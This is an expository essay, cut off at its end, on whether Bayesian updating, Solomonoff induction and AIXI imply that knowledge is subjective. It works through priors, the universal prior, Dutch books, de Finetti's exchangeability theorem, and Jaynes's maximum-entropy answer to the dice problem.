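# Subjectivism and objectivism about knowledge in Bayesian updating, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

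## Three models of an ideal learner and four meanings of "subjective"

Bayesian updating, Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical models of an ideal learner. In each, a reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a number for how plausible it is, and revises the numbers as observations come in. Bayesian updating is the general method and dates from the eighteenth century. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies the method to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in a series of papers and a 2005 book, adds actions and rewards. Supporters of the three models treat them as standards for what a reasoner with unlimited time and memory ought to believe given what it has seen, although none of them describes how people actually learn.

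People have drawn opposite conclusions from these models about what knowledge is. Subjectivists point out that each learner has only its own starting point and observations to go on, and conclude that knowledge is fundamentally subjective. A strong version of this view holds that whatever is objective in mathematics comes down to logical omniscience, which means certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. It also holds that the laws of physics belong to one special case among all possible epistemic situations. An epistemic situation is a way things might be for a reasoner, including who and where in the world the reasoner is. Objectivists answer that the mathematics of these models fixes a common standard of belief, or that it makes no sense without a world that learners share. The two sides often use the word "subjective" for different claims.

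### Bayes' rule and a small example

Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, died in 1761 and left behind an essay on a problem about chances. Suppose an event has happened a certain number of times and failed to happen a certain number of times. How likely is it that the event's true chance lies between any two given values? Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that almost all work on probability up to then had run in the other direction, from a known mechanism to the probability of an outcome. Bayes wanted to get from the outcomes back to the mechanism. The rule that now carries his name does this for any hypothesis H and any evidence E:

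$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the reasoner assigns to the hypothesis before any evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The reasoner multiplies the two, then divides by the sum of the corresponding products for all the hypotheses being considered, so that the results add up to one. The result for each hypothesis, P(H | E), is its posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

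Bayes' rule follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability, so anyone who accepts the axioms of probability has already accepted it. But the rule can't produce the prior a reasoner starts with. Her beliefs today depend on what she believed yesterday and what she has learned since, and yesterday's beliefs depend in the same way on those of the day before. As Rathmanner and Hutter remark, at some point there is no day before, and she has to start with some prior.

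Here is the smallest case that shows everything at work. A device prints bits one at a time, and a learner considers three hypotheses about it. "Always 1" has a prior weight of 1/8, "alternating 1, 0" has 1/16, and "fair coin" has 1/2. These add up to 11/16, which may look like a slip. But the definition of a Bayesian mixture that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses requires only that the weights add up to at most 1, and the division in Bayes' rule takes care of the shortfall. Now the device prints 1, four times in a row. The joint weight of a hypothesis is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the bits so far:

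| Bits so far | "Always 1" | "Alternating 1, 0" | "Fair coin" | Probability of "always 1" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1111 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/32 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

"Always 1" never loses any weight, since it gave probability 1 to everything that happened. "Alternating 1, 0" drops out at the second bit. "Fair coin" survives but halves each time. After 1111 the total is 5/32, of which "always 1" holds 4/32, or 0.8. The prediction for the fifth bit averages over the survivors: 0.8 times 1, plus 0.2 times one half, makes 0.9. (The dip after the first bit is no error. At that point "alternating 1, 0" is still alive and predicts a 0.)

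The learner predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, which statisticians call a Bayes mixture, so it never has to choose one. However, it can miss a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes. Suppose the device repeatedly prints four 1s followed by a 0. The first 0 rules out "always 1" and leaves "fair coin" with probability 1. From then on, the learner predicts every bit with probability one half, however many times the pattern repeats.

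### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's remedy was to put in every hypothesis that a computer could work with. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue for lay readers, describes the idea as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions, that is, all those whose probabilities a program can calculate. The construction needs a universal machine U, a computer able to run every program. Programs are strings of bits, and so is the record of what the learner has observed. The probability of a record x is then

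$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, whatever they print afterwards. It includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x without their last bit. Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 3-bit program adds 1/8 and a 300-bit program adds almost nothing. This weighting is the universal prior. To find the probability of a given next bit, the learner divides the probability of the record with that bit added by the probability of the record without it.

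Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weight of a program, 2^(-ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits, by treating all bit strings of some large length L equally. Each string gets probability 2^(-L). A program of ℓ bits runs the same way whatever bits follow it, so it can be padded to length L in 2^(L-ℓ) ways. Together, the padded copies have probability 2^(L-ℓ) times 2^(-L), which is 2^(-ℓ). Shorter programs get more weight because they have more padded copies. Equivalently, if a fair coin toss determines each bit of the machine's input, M(x) is the probability that the machine prints x. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as reconciling Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data, with William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. The number of bits a given pattern needs depends on which universal machine one uses.

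A program can represent a fair coin even though the program's output is fixed. On a machine with a one-bit instruction that means "copy the rest of the input to the output", that instruction followed by 1111 is a five-bit program that prints 1111. Its weight is 1/32, the same as the joint weight of "fair coin" in the last row of the table. More generally, Rathmanner and Hutter report that summing over deterministic programs gives the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, as a Bayes mixture over random processes in which each process has weight 2^(-K), where K is the length of its shortest description.

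Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. Sterkenburg credits the exact framework to Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, in work from 1970 and 1971. In Levin's version, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. A program that prints 1111 and then nothing more counts towards M(1111) but not towards M(11110) or M(11111).

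Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but one can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. The estimate rises towards the true value, though one never knows how large the remaining error is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such values. Sterkenburg shows that the approximate predictions need not improve from one round of computing to the next, though they converge in the limit.

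### AIXI

A Solomonoff learner only watches. AIXI acts, and what it sees next may depend on what it did. Life for AIXI comes in numbered cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k (moving a limb, say), and the environment returns an observation o_k (a camera image) and a reward r_k, which is a number. Rewards can be rare: a chess player might get +1 for a won game, -1 for a lost one, and 0 at every move in between. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

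$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, and 2^(-ℓ(q)) is its weight, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that return exactly the observations and rewards in the formula when the universal machine runs them on AIXI's actions. For past cycles, these are the observations and rewards AIXI received, so a program that got any of them wrong is excluded. AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as Solomonoff's distribution M with actions included.

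The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to m, the last cycle of the agent's life. Each remaining cycle has a sum and a maximum to the left of the bracket. The sum averages over what the environment might return, and the maximum picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" at the far left selects the action that achieves the highest value. Roughly, the agent takes the action that leads to the most total reward, on average over every program that could have produced its history, with short programs counting for more, and assuming that it will keep choosing well.

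The order of the sums and maxima matters because it lets AIXI choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. In a toy case, AIXI has two cycles left, two levers, and two possible environments, one of three bits and one of four, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 1 every time. In the three-bit environment the right lever does nothing. In the four-bit environment the first pull on the right lever gives no reward but switches on a light, and the next pull on it gives 5. Pulling left twice earns 2 for certain. Any plan that starts with the right lever and fixes the second pull in advance earns at most 5/3 on average. But if AIXI pulls right first, then pulls right again if the light comes on and left if it doesn't, it earns 7/3 on average, so it tries the right lever first. AIXI needs no separate term for curiosity, because maximizing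 expected reward already leads it to explore whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

An agent that knew the true environment could choose the best policy for it. AIXI does not know the true environment, so it plans against the universal mixture of all environments, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes. The same paper points out that several policies may tie for best, so the definition does not always pick out one agent. This slightly corrects Hutter's remark that the formula fixes AIXI's actions uniquely, given a universal machine and a lifetime. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the standard result that no other agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is defined to maximize this average, so the result should not impress us too much. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is not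 computable, but Hutter cites a scaled-down approximation that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

### Four claims under one word

A person who calls knowledge subjective on the strength of these models might mean any of the following:

1. Subjectivism about probability: probabilities describe a reasoner's uncertainty, not a property of the world.
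2. Permissivism: logic and evidence leave more than one prior rational. Its denial is the uniqueness thesis.
3. First-person hypotheses: what a reasoner ultimately weighs are hypotheses that predict the observations of one particular observer.
4. Subjectivism about facts: what is true, including what the laws of nature are, depends on the subject.

Subjectivists and objectivists disagree about how far down this list of claims someone must go if they adopt the formalisms. None of the claims implies the next, so accepting the first does not commit anyone to the rest.

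Rathmanner and Hutter defend subjectivism about probability with an example in which two men, Fred and Scott, draw balls from the same urn and put each ball back. Fred happens to draw 50 white and 20 black, and Scott 30 white and 40 black. Fred will estimate the ratio of white to black balls in the urn at roughly 5 to 2 and Scott at roughly 3 to 4, and both estimates are reasonable whatever the urn contains. Similarly, once a coin has been tossed, its path is almost entirely settled, so the probability of one half measures what the onlookers don't know. The online essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* describes uncertainty as a fact about one's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. On a rival view, some probabilities exist in the world itself, and most of the support for this view comes from quantum physics.

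The urn story does not favour permissivism, though. Fred and Scott differ because they have seen different balls. If they began with the same prior, swapping their records would swap their beliefs. One can hold that probability is degree of belief and also that there is exactly one right degree of belief for each body of evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter come close to this view, since they treat probability as belief throughout and call the universal prior "completely objective".

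Permissivism holds that learners with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. Suppose a second learner watches the device print 1111 and considers the same three hypotheses as before, but gives "always 1" a prior weight of 1/64 instead of 1/8. The joint weights for "always 1" and "fair coin" are now 1/64 and 1/32, so "always 1" has probability 1/3 and the next bit is 1 with probability 2/3. The first learner gave that bit a probability of 0.9. A permissivist can accept both learners as rational, while the uniqueness thesis implies that at least one started with the wrong prior. Sterkenburg describes permissivism as the establishment view among Bayesians and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule, but puts no constraint on the prior. In *Beliefs about unobserved*,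 De Canson uses "subjectivism" for a similar view, on which agents ought to be logically omniscient and there is no further norm of rationality. De Canson grants that both claims face objections that seem conclusive, but sets out to show what is attractive about the view.

A permissivist does not need first-person hypotheses. A statistician estimating the bias of a coin may accept that a colleague's different prior is as rational as her own, but her hypothesis that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time is about the coin and mentions neither of them. In Solomonoff induction and AIXI, by contrast, the string x that a program must reproduce is the learner's own record, which for AIXI consists of the agent's camera images and rewards. A program that describes a whole universe perfectly but prints a different string gets no weight. This supports the third claim, or at least makes the first-person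 reading the natural one. It does not depend on permissivism, because learners would still weigh first-person hypotheses even if they all had to use the same universal machine.

The gap between first-person hypotheses and subjectivism about facts is the widest on the list and the easiest to overlook. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter 2009) argues that a complete theory must locate the observer in an objective universe, though its title suggests subjectivism about facts. Hutter first considers an absurd universe made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string occurs somewhere in it, so a complete description of our own universe does too, but this theory of everything predicts nothing until we know where in the string we are. An observer who knew that she was in the middle of the stretch 001011011 could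 predict 0010 on her left and 1011 on her right. For Hutter, a complete theory therefore combines an objective theory of the universe with a subjective observer localisation, which specifies which observations in that universe are one's own. Astronomers on Earth and Mars would need different localisations but could share every law of physics. Hutter explicitly separates the observer's subjective experience from the objectively existing universe.

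A subjectivist about facts goes further. If Fred and Scott ended up with different best programs for their observations, she would say that each program is true for the one who holds it, and that there is no further question of which is right. This claim is not part of Bayes' rule, Solomonoff's sum or the AIXI formula. The usual theorems about these learners assume a true environment, which Rathmanner and Hutter write as μ, and measure how fast the learner's predictions approach it. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which reworks the agent in terms of quantum information, lists "objective histories" among the assumptions of the classical version. These assumptions don't refute the subjectivist. An objective history, in AIXI's case, may be no more than a definite record of one agent's actions and percepts, and μ is the true source of one learner's observations, so two learners could each have their own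 μ.

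## The case for subjectivism

The strong version of subjectivism comes from a short comment by Noosphere89 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Noosphere89 thinks human intuitions about objectivity tend to be wrong in the general case. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, and the meaning of "subjective" varies among them.

1. The ideal formalisms of learning (Bayesian updating, Solomonoff induction and AIXI) are correct in general. This uses none of the four meanings of "subjective". Hutter, who believes in an objectively existing universe, could accept it.
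2. These formalisms are subjectivist. The commenter does not say in which sense. Subjectivism about probability is the easiest reading to accept, and first-person hypotheses also fit Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Permissivism and subjectivism about facts would each need an argument of their own.
3. The formalisms assume logical omniscience, so they already contain every objective mathematical truth. They therefore cover everything that people are right to treat as objective, and more. This again uses none of the four meanings. If anything it sets a limit to permissivism, since two logically omniscient learners cannot disagree about a theorem, whatever their priors.
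4. Laws need not treat everyone alike. On a server for the video game Minecraft, an administrator can change rules that ordinary players have to treat as fixed. What matters here is which rules a particular player faces, so the premise uses first-person hypotheses.
5. So objective physical laws are a special case of all possible epistemic situations, which the commenter describes as a proper class (in mathematics, a collection too large to be a set). Epistemic situations are always some particular reasoner's, so this too is a claim about first-person hypotheses. It becomes subjectivism about facts only if nothing is true beyond what holds for each reasoner.

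The commenter dismisses as irrelevant the question of whether objectivity fails in our own universe, because the claim is about the general case.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the commenter doesn't argue for. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage had argued for it long before. They started with one person's degrees of belief, asked what conditions she must meet to be consistent, and tried to derive the rest of probability theory from those conditions, including the parts that seem objective.

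### Degrees of belief and sure loss

The Cambridge philosopher Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, partly as a reply to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes had argued that objective logical relations connect any body of evidence with any conclusion and fix how strongly the evidence entitles us to believe it. If Keynes was right, so is the uniqueness thesis. Ramsey replied that no such relations seem to exist. According to *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (De Canson, 2025), he doubted them because the premises of a valid deduction already contain its conclusion, whereas he found it absurd to suppose that the premises of an inductive argument contain part of its conclusion.

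He therefore needed another source for the numbers, and he measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Bets are the simplest case. Suppose Anna believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow. Then she regards £6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. Suppose she also believes to degree 0.6 that it will stay dry. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on rain and a ticket on dry weather for £12 in all. Exactly one of them will pay £10, so she loses £2 whatever the weather. If both her degrees of belief were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for £8 and she would have to pay out £10, so she would again lose £2.

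A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Anna can avoid one here only if her two degrees of belief add up to 1, as the axioms of probability require. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician who reached the subjective view independently of Ramsey and at almost the same time, used such bets to argue for the axioms in general. Conversely, if Anna obeys the axioms, no finite set of bets at her own prices can guarantee her a loss. The average gain from such a set is zero by her own probabilities, which would be impossible if she lost in every possible case. Subjectivists call degrees of belief that obey the axioms coherent.

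The American statistician Savage gave an argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that does not rely on bets with a bookmaker, so it applies even if Anna refuses to bet. He laid down conditions on a person's preferences, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He proved that a person who meets all the conditions chooses as if she had coherent degrees of belief and were maximizing the expected value of the results to her. De Canson notes that Ramsey's essay contained a forerunner of this proof.

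These arguments are about the beliefs a person holds at one time. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that they don't establish how she should revise her beliefs when she gets new evidence. In the 1970s David Lewis devised another Dutch book to fill this gap. If Anna plans to respond to some piece of evidence by departing from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows her plan can guarantee himself a profit by combining bets made before the evidence arrives with bets made after it.

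Anna is coherent if she gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, and equally coherent with 0.99 and 0.01, so coherence does not determine her prior. Ramsey compared the laws of probability to formal logic, which can be used to check what is consistent with a person's premises but not to criticise the premises themselves. The Dutch book argument does not establish permissivism, however, because rationality might demand more than coherence. Ramsey thought that it demands nothing more, because he could not find the probability relations Keynes described.

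### De Finetti's representation theorem

Statisticians often speak of a coin's unknown chance of landing heads. This is awkward for anyone who thinks probabilities are degrees of belief. Anna knows her own degree of belief in heads, and de Finetti denied that there was any other probability for her to be ignorant of. Yet estimating unknown chances is a large part of statisticians' work, and they do it successfully, so de Finetti had to explain this work in terms of degrees of belief.

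He began with Anna's judgement that the order of the outcomes does not matter, which she can make without any opinion about chances. She finds HHT, HTH and THH equally probable, because each contains two heads and one tail. The outcomes are then exchangeable for her. She need not regard the tosses as independent, and may well expect a third head more strongly after seeing two.

Now Anna imagines a thousand tosses and considers the first three. If she knew that exactly 700 of the thousand would be heads, she would find every arrangement of those heads equally probable, because order does not matter to her. The first three tosses would then be like three draws, without replacement, from an urn that holds 700 balls marked H and 300 marked T. Anna does not know the total, so her beliefs about the first three tosses are a weighted average over 1,001 urns, one for each possible number of heads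 from 0 to 1,000. The weight of each urn is her probability for that number of heads.

The last step is to let the number of tosses grow. Taking three balls out of a thousand hardly changes what is left. With 700 H balls, the probability of drawing three in a row is 0.3426, and if she put each ball back it would be 0.7 cubed, or 0.3430. As the imagined sequence gets longer this difference shrinks to nothing, and each urn comes to behave like a coin with a fixed chance p of heads and independent tosses. Anna's weights for the urns become weights for the possible values of p. For any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads, de Finetti's theorem gives her probability as

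$$P(\text{sequence}) = \int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p)$$

The expression p^k(1−p)^(n−k) is the probability of that sequence for a coin whose chance of heads is p. The integral averages this probability over the values of p, using Anna's weights, which F describes. Someone who believed that the coin had an objective chance of heads, but was unsure what it was, would use the same formula, with F as her prior over the chance. She would assign the same probabilities to the tosses as Anna and be willing to bet at the same prices. The theorem also guarantees that only one F fits Anna's beliefs.

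The order has to be irrelevant to Anna in sequences of every length. If an urn contains one H ball and one T ball, drawing both without replacement gives HT and TH a probability of 1/2 each, so the order does not matter. But no average over coins can reproduce this, because a coin with probability p of landing H gives HT a probability of p(1−p), which is never more than 1/4.

The best-known case is the one in which Anna spreads her weight evenly over all values of p. This is the same as finding every total number of heads equally probable. In three tosses there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads, so each total has probability 1/4. In four tosses there are five possible totals, each with probability 1/5. Only one sequence of three tosses contains three heads, so HHH has probability 1/4, and HHHH has probability 1/5 for the same reason. (The integrals of p³ and p⁴ from 0 to 1 are indeed 1/4 and 1/5.)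 After three heads in three tosses, her probability for another is

$$P(H \mid HHH) = \frac{P(HHHH)}{P(HHH)} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = \frac{4}{5}$$

After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Anna begins at 1/2 and moves to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 as the first three tosses land heads. She has learned from experience, and she did not need a hypothesis about the coin's chance to do the calculation with totals.

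Exchangeability does not force the figure of 4/5 on her. Other people may be just as indifferent to order, start from the same probability of 1/2, and respond quite differently to the same three heads:

| Weight over the chance of heads | Next toss heads, before any tosses | Next toss heads, after HHH |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| As if an even spread had already met 9 heads and 9 tails | 1/2 | 13/23, or about 0.57 |
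| All on 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half on 0 and half on 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All four people are coherent. The person in the third row is certain that the coin is fair and will never learn anything from its tosses. The person in the last row is sure that the coin always lands the same way, and she learns which way from one toss.

### Recovering the objective from the subjective

Exchangeability, which de Finetti worked out between 1928 and 1930, made the subjective view usable. Galavotti argues in *The notion of subjective probability* that it filled the gap between frequencies and degrees of belief. Subjectivism could become a full interpretation of probability and gain credibility among statisticians only once de Finetti had connected the two. The University of Pittsburgh's *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000* also presents exchangeability as his way of connecting subjective probability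 with traditional statistical procedures.

Subjectivists take the theorem as a model because it assumes so little. Anna's beliefs only have to be coherent and have a symmetry, and they will look just like uncertainty about an unknown objective chance. This fails without the symmetry. The learner who weighed "always 1", "alternating 1, 0" and "fair coin" gives the sequence 10 a joint weight of 3/16 and the sequence 01 only 2/16, because "alternating 1, 0" allows the first and rules out the second. No prior over an unknown chance of 1 can represent those beliefs. So beliefs that look like uncertainty about a chance are a special case of coherent beliefs. The LessWrong commenter similarly takes objective laws to be a special case of epistemic situations, but de Finetti could specify his special case exactly and prove the result.

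De Finetti took a similar view of laws of nature. In his 1931 essay *Probabilism*, he wrote that what people used to call natural laws amount to events that we expect with practical certainty. He thought they remain useful for forecasting as "laws of thought", and that calling them true would be meaningless and add nothing to their practical value. He compared his position to the physicist Ernst Mach's, and wrote that by a "positive fact" each of us means only his own subjective impression.

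This goes well beyond subjectivism about probability and comes close to subjectivism about facts. The representation theorem does not support so strong a claim. It shows that a person who believes in an unknown chance and a person who is merely indifferent to order can have the same probabilities for every sequence of tosses, but it does not settle which of them is right about the coin. An objectivist can even use the theorem for her own side, by arguing that Anna may be indifferent to order because she already thinks of the coin as a physical object that behaves the same way on every toss. A subjectivist will answer that this is just one more of Anna's beliefs, and that other people can be indifferent to order without it.

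### Absurd priors and the problem of induction

If rationality requires only coherence, people with very strange beliefs can be rational. Suppose a gambler believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely. When he has seen h heads and t tails, he gives heads a probability of (t+1)/(h+t+2) on the next toss. After three heads in a row he gives a fourth a probability of 1/5, while Anna, with her even spread, gives it 4/5. After 98 heads in a row he gives another a probability of 1/100. He is coherent, because any rule that gives each next toss a probability between 0 and 1 also fixes consistent probabilities for whole sequences. His beliefs are not exchangeable (he gives HHT a probability of 1/8 and HTH 1/6), but coherence doesn't require them to be. He may lose a lot of money betting on this coin, but no bookmaker can offer him a set of bets that he would accept and that would guarantee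 him a loss.

The gambler illustrates an old problem. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could justify any inference from things we have observed to things we have not. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how to learn from experience, but what a person learns depends on her prior, which coherence barely constrains. De Canson quotes two philosophers, Samir Okasha and Marc Lange, who conclude for this reason that Bayesian updating alone does not justify induction. Ramsey had already argued that updated beliefs are justified only if the initial ones were, and that asking whether the initial ones are justified is meaningless. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, reports a broader criticism by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose targets include both subjective and objective Bayesian accounts.

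Subjectivists usually reply that induction never had more than a conditional justification. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the classic statement of this view in his 2000 book *Hume's Problem*. We don't expect deductive logic to prove the premises of an argument, and Howson thought that inductive reasoning works in the same way, so we need substantial assumptions to reach substantial conclusions. The prior supplies the assumptions and the posterior is the conclusion. Simon Huttegger argues similarly in a 2017 book, from which Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "establishment view". Sterkenburg compares the need for a prior with a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. On this view the gambler reasons correctly from assumptions that the rest of us don't share.

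Howson did not think anyone else could do better. Daniel Steel had tried to validate simple induction using formal learning theory, the study of which methods of inquiry eventually reach the truth. In *No answer to Hume*, Howson (2011) argued that this theory cannot in principle answer Hume's claim that every attempt to justify induction begs the question.

### De Canson's criticism

De Canson grants Howson a good deal before objecting. Howson only sketched his position, so de Canson first fills it in, drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that inquiry can only start from the beliefs we actually have, prejudices included, and that it is useless to pretend to doubt them all. On this kind of view, only changes in belief need justification. Bayes' rule then looks like a complete answer to Hume, because it specifies how to change our beliefs without specifying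 where we should have started.

The claim that a person ought to follow Bayes' rule can be read in two ways. On the wide-scope reading, Anna ought to avoid the combination of having her prior, learning the evidence, and failing to adopt the matching posterior. This does not settle which posterior she ought to adopt, because her prior may be at fault. On the narrow-scope reading, if she has this prior and learns the evidence, she ought to adopt the matching posterior even if the prior is at fault. Howson needs the narrow-scope reading because a rule of inference has to determine what to conclude, but the Dutch book argument for updating supports only the wide-scope reading.

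The best-known support for the narrow-scope reading is an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. They show that a person who plans to update by Bayes' rule can expect her later beliefs to be as accurate as possible. But she calculates this expectation with her prior, so it has no authority if the prior has none. De Canson makes the same point about Bayes' rule itself. Following the rule means keeping as much of one's earlier outlook as the evidence allows, and it is unclear why a person should do that if her outlook was only a prejudice. On the narrow-scope reading, our gambler ought to give a fourth head a probability of 1/5 after seeing three heads. It is hard to see why he ought to, unless he had some reason to hold his prior. So the rule cannot be justified separately from the prior, although Howson's reply requires that it can be.

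The criticism seems right, but it does less damage to permissivism than to Howson's answer to Hume. Several priors might each deserve enough trust to be worth preserving, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. A subjectivist can also retreat to the wide-scope reading, on which the gambler would still be inconsistent if he kept his prior and updated in some other way, though she can then no longer tell him what to believe about the fourth toss. It isn't clear that Howson would have minded. Sterkenburg points out that Howson did not count updating by Bayes' rule among the core principles of Bayesianism, and de Canson acknowledges that the reconstruction goes beyond what Howson claimed.

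De Canson leaves two options for those who do want an answer to Hume. They can look for a justification of priors, which orthodox Bayesianism does not offer, or they can keep saying that only changes in belief need justifying and give up Bayes' rule as the logic of those changes. Ramsey had already given up Bayes' rule in that role. He judged a habit of inference by whether the beliefs it produces are true more often than those other habits would produce, and he recommended matching degrees of belief to observed frequencies. By that test, the gambler's habit is bad if long runs of heads usually continue, however coherent he is. His prior does not settle whether they usually continue, because that depends on the coins.

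## The case for objectivism

Objectivists think that the gambler who expects tails after a run of heads has made a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is. For the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the gambler's information does not support his probabilities. The philosopher David Lewis would have compared those probabilities with the coin's real chance of landing heads, which he took to be a feature of the world. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch care less about degrees of belief than about whether theories survive criticism. These positions conflict with each other as well as with subjectivism. Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that probabilities describe uncertainty, and thought belief in physical chances was a confusion.

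### Same information, same probabilities

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) accepted that a prior is subjective in that it describes somebody's state of knowledge, which no experiment could measure. But he thought that a prior fit for science must also be objective, meaning that it does not depend on its user's personality. So two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Savage's school denied this, and Jaynes replied that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology".

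His requirement allows people to disagree when they know different things. If all we know about a 14-year-old boy is that he has survived 14 years out of 14, Laplace's rule of succession gives him a probability of 15/16 of surviving another year. The same rule gives his 75-year-old grandfather a better chance, 76/77. Critics used such results to ridicule Laplace. Bayesian Programming's *Objectivism versus subjectivism controversy and the “mind projection fallacy”* gives the standard defence that we find the figures absurd because we know more about human life than the rule uses.

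Jaynes's requirement is close to the uniqueness thesis, which the philosopher Roger White defended in his 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness". White asks us to suppose that the evidence in a trial makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty, and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. A juror could then skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Her belief would be rational either way, and it is hard to see why weighing the evidence would be more likely to lead her to the truth. White finds this absurd and concludes that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that the juror has her own standards for weighing evidence, and that by those standards, following them is more likely to lead her to the truth than taking the pill. This reply is consistent, but the gambler can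 defend his own standards in the same way.

White's argument doesn't identify the right prior, however. For that one needs a method, and Jaynes had one.

### The die that averages 4.5

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes posed a problem about a die. Someone has tossed it a very large number of times, and we know only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. Jaynes asked what probability we should give to each face on the next toss.

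Many answers fit the average. We could put half the probability on 3 and half on 6, but we would then be claiming that the die never lands on 1, 2, 4 or 5, and nothing in the information supports that. Jaynes wanted the answer that fits the average and otherwise assumes as little as possible. He measured this by entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over the six faces. Entropy is highest when all the faces are equally probable and zero when one face is certain. Maximizing it, while keeping the average at 4.5, gives probabilities of the form

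$$p_n = \frac{e^{\lambda n}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{2\lambda}+\cdots+e^{6\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.371$$

Each face is therefore about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. The probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

Jaynes justified entropy by counting. If 20 tosses of a die total 90 spots, the average is 4.5. Ten 3s and ten 6s give this total and can occur in 184,756 different orders. One 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s also give it, and can occur in about 168 billion orders. These frequencies are about as close to Jaynes's probabilities as 20 tosses can get. The imbalance grows with the number of tosses, so in a long series almost all the sequences with the right average have frequencies close to the ones that maximize entropy.

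Jaynes did not claim that the die must behave this way. If its long-run frequencies turned out differently, he would conclude that something he had not known about was also constraining it. He thought this had already happened in physics. Around 1900, calculations by the physicist Willard Gibbs, which Jaynes regarded as an application of maximum entropy, gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, which is the basis of quantum theory. On Jaynes's view, Gibbs's probabilities were right for someone with Gibbs's information, even though his predictions failed.

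However, other methods also arguably use only the given information. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, van Enk (2014) supposes that the die has a fixed chance of landing on each face, and begins by spreading belief evenly over every possible set of six chances. He then uses Bayes' rule to update on the news that the average is 4.5, which rules out every set that would give a different average. He also tries a mixed method, maximizing the entropy of the beliefs about the chances instead of the entropy of the six faces.

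| Face | Jaynes | Bayes' rule, from an even spread over chances | Maximum entropy for beliefs about chances |
|---|---|---|---|
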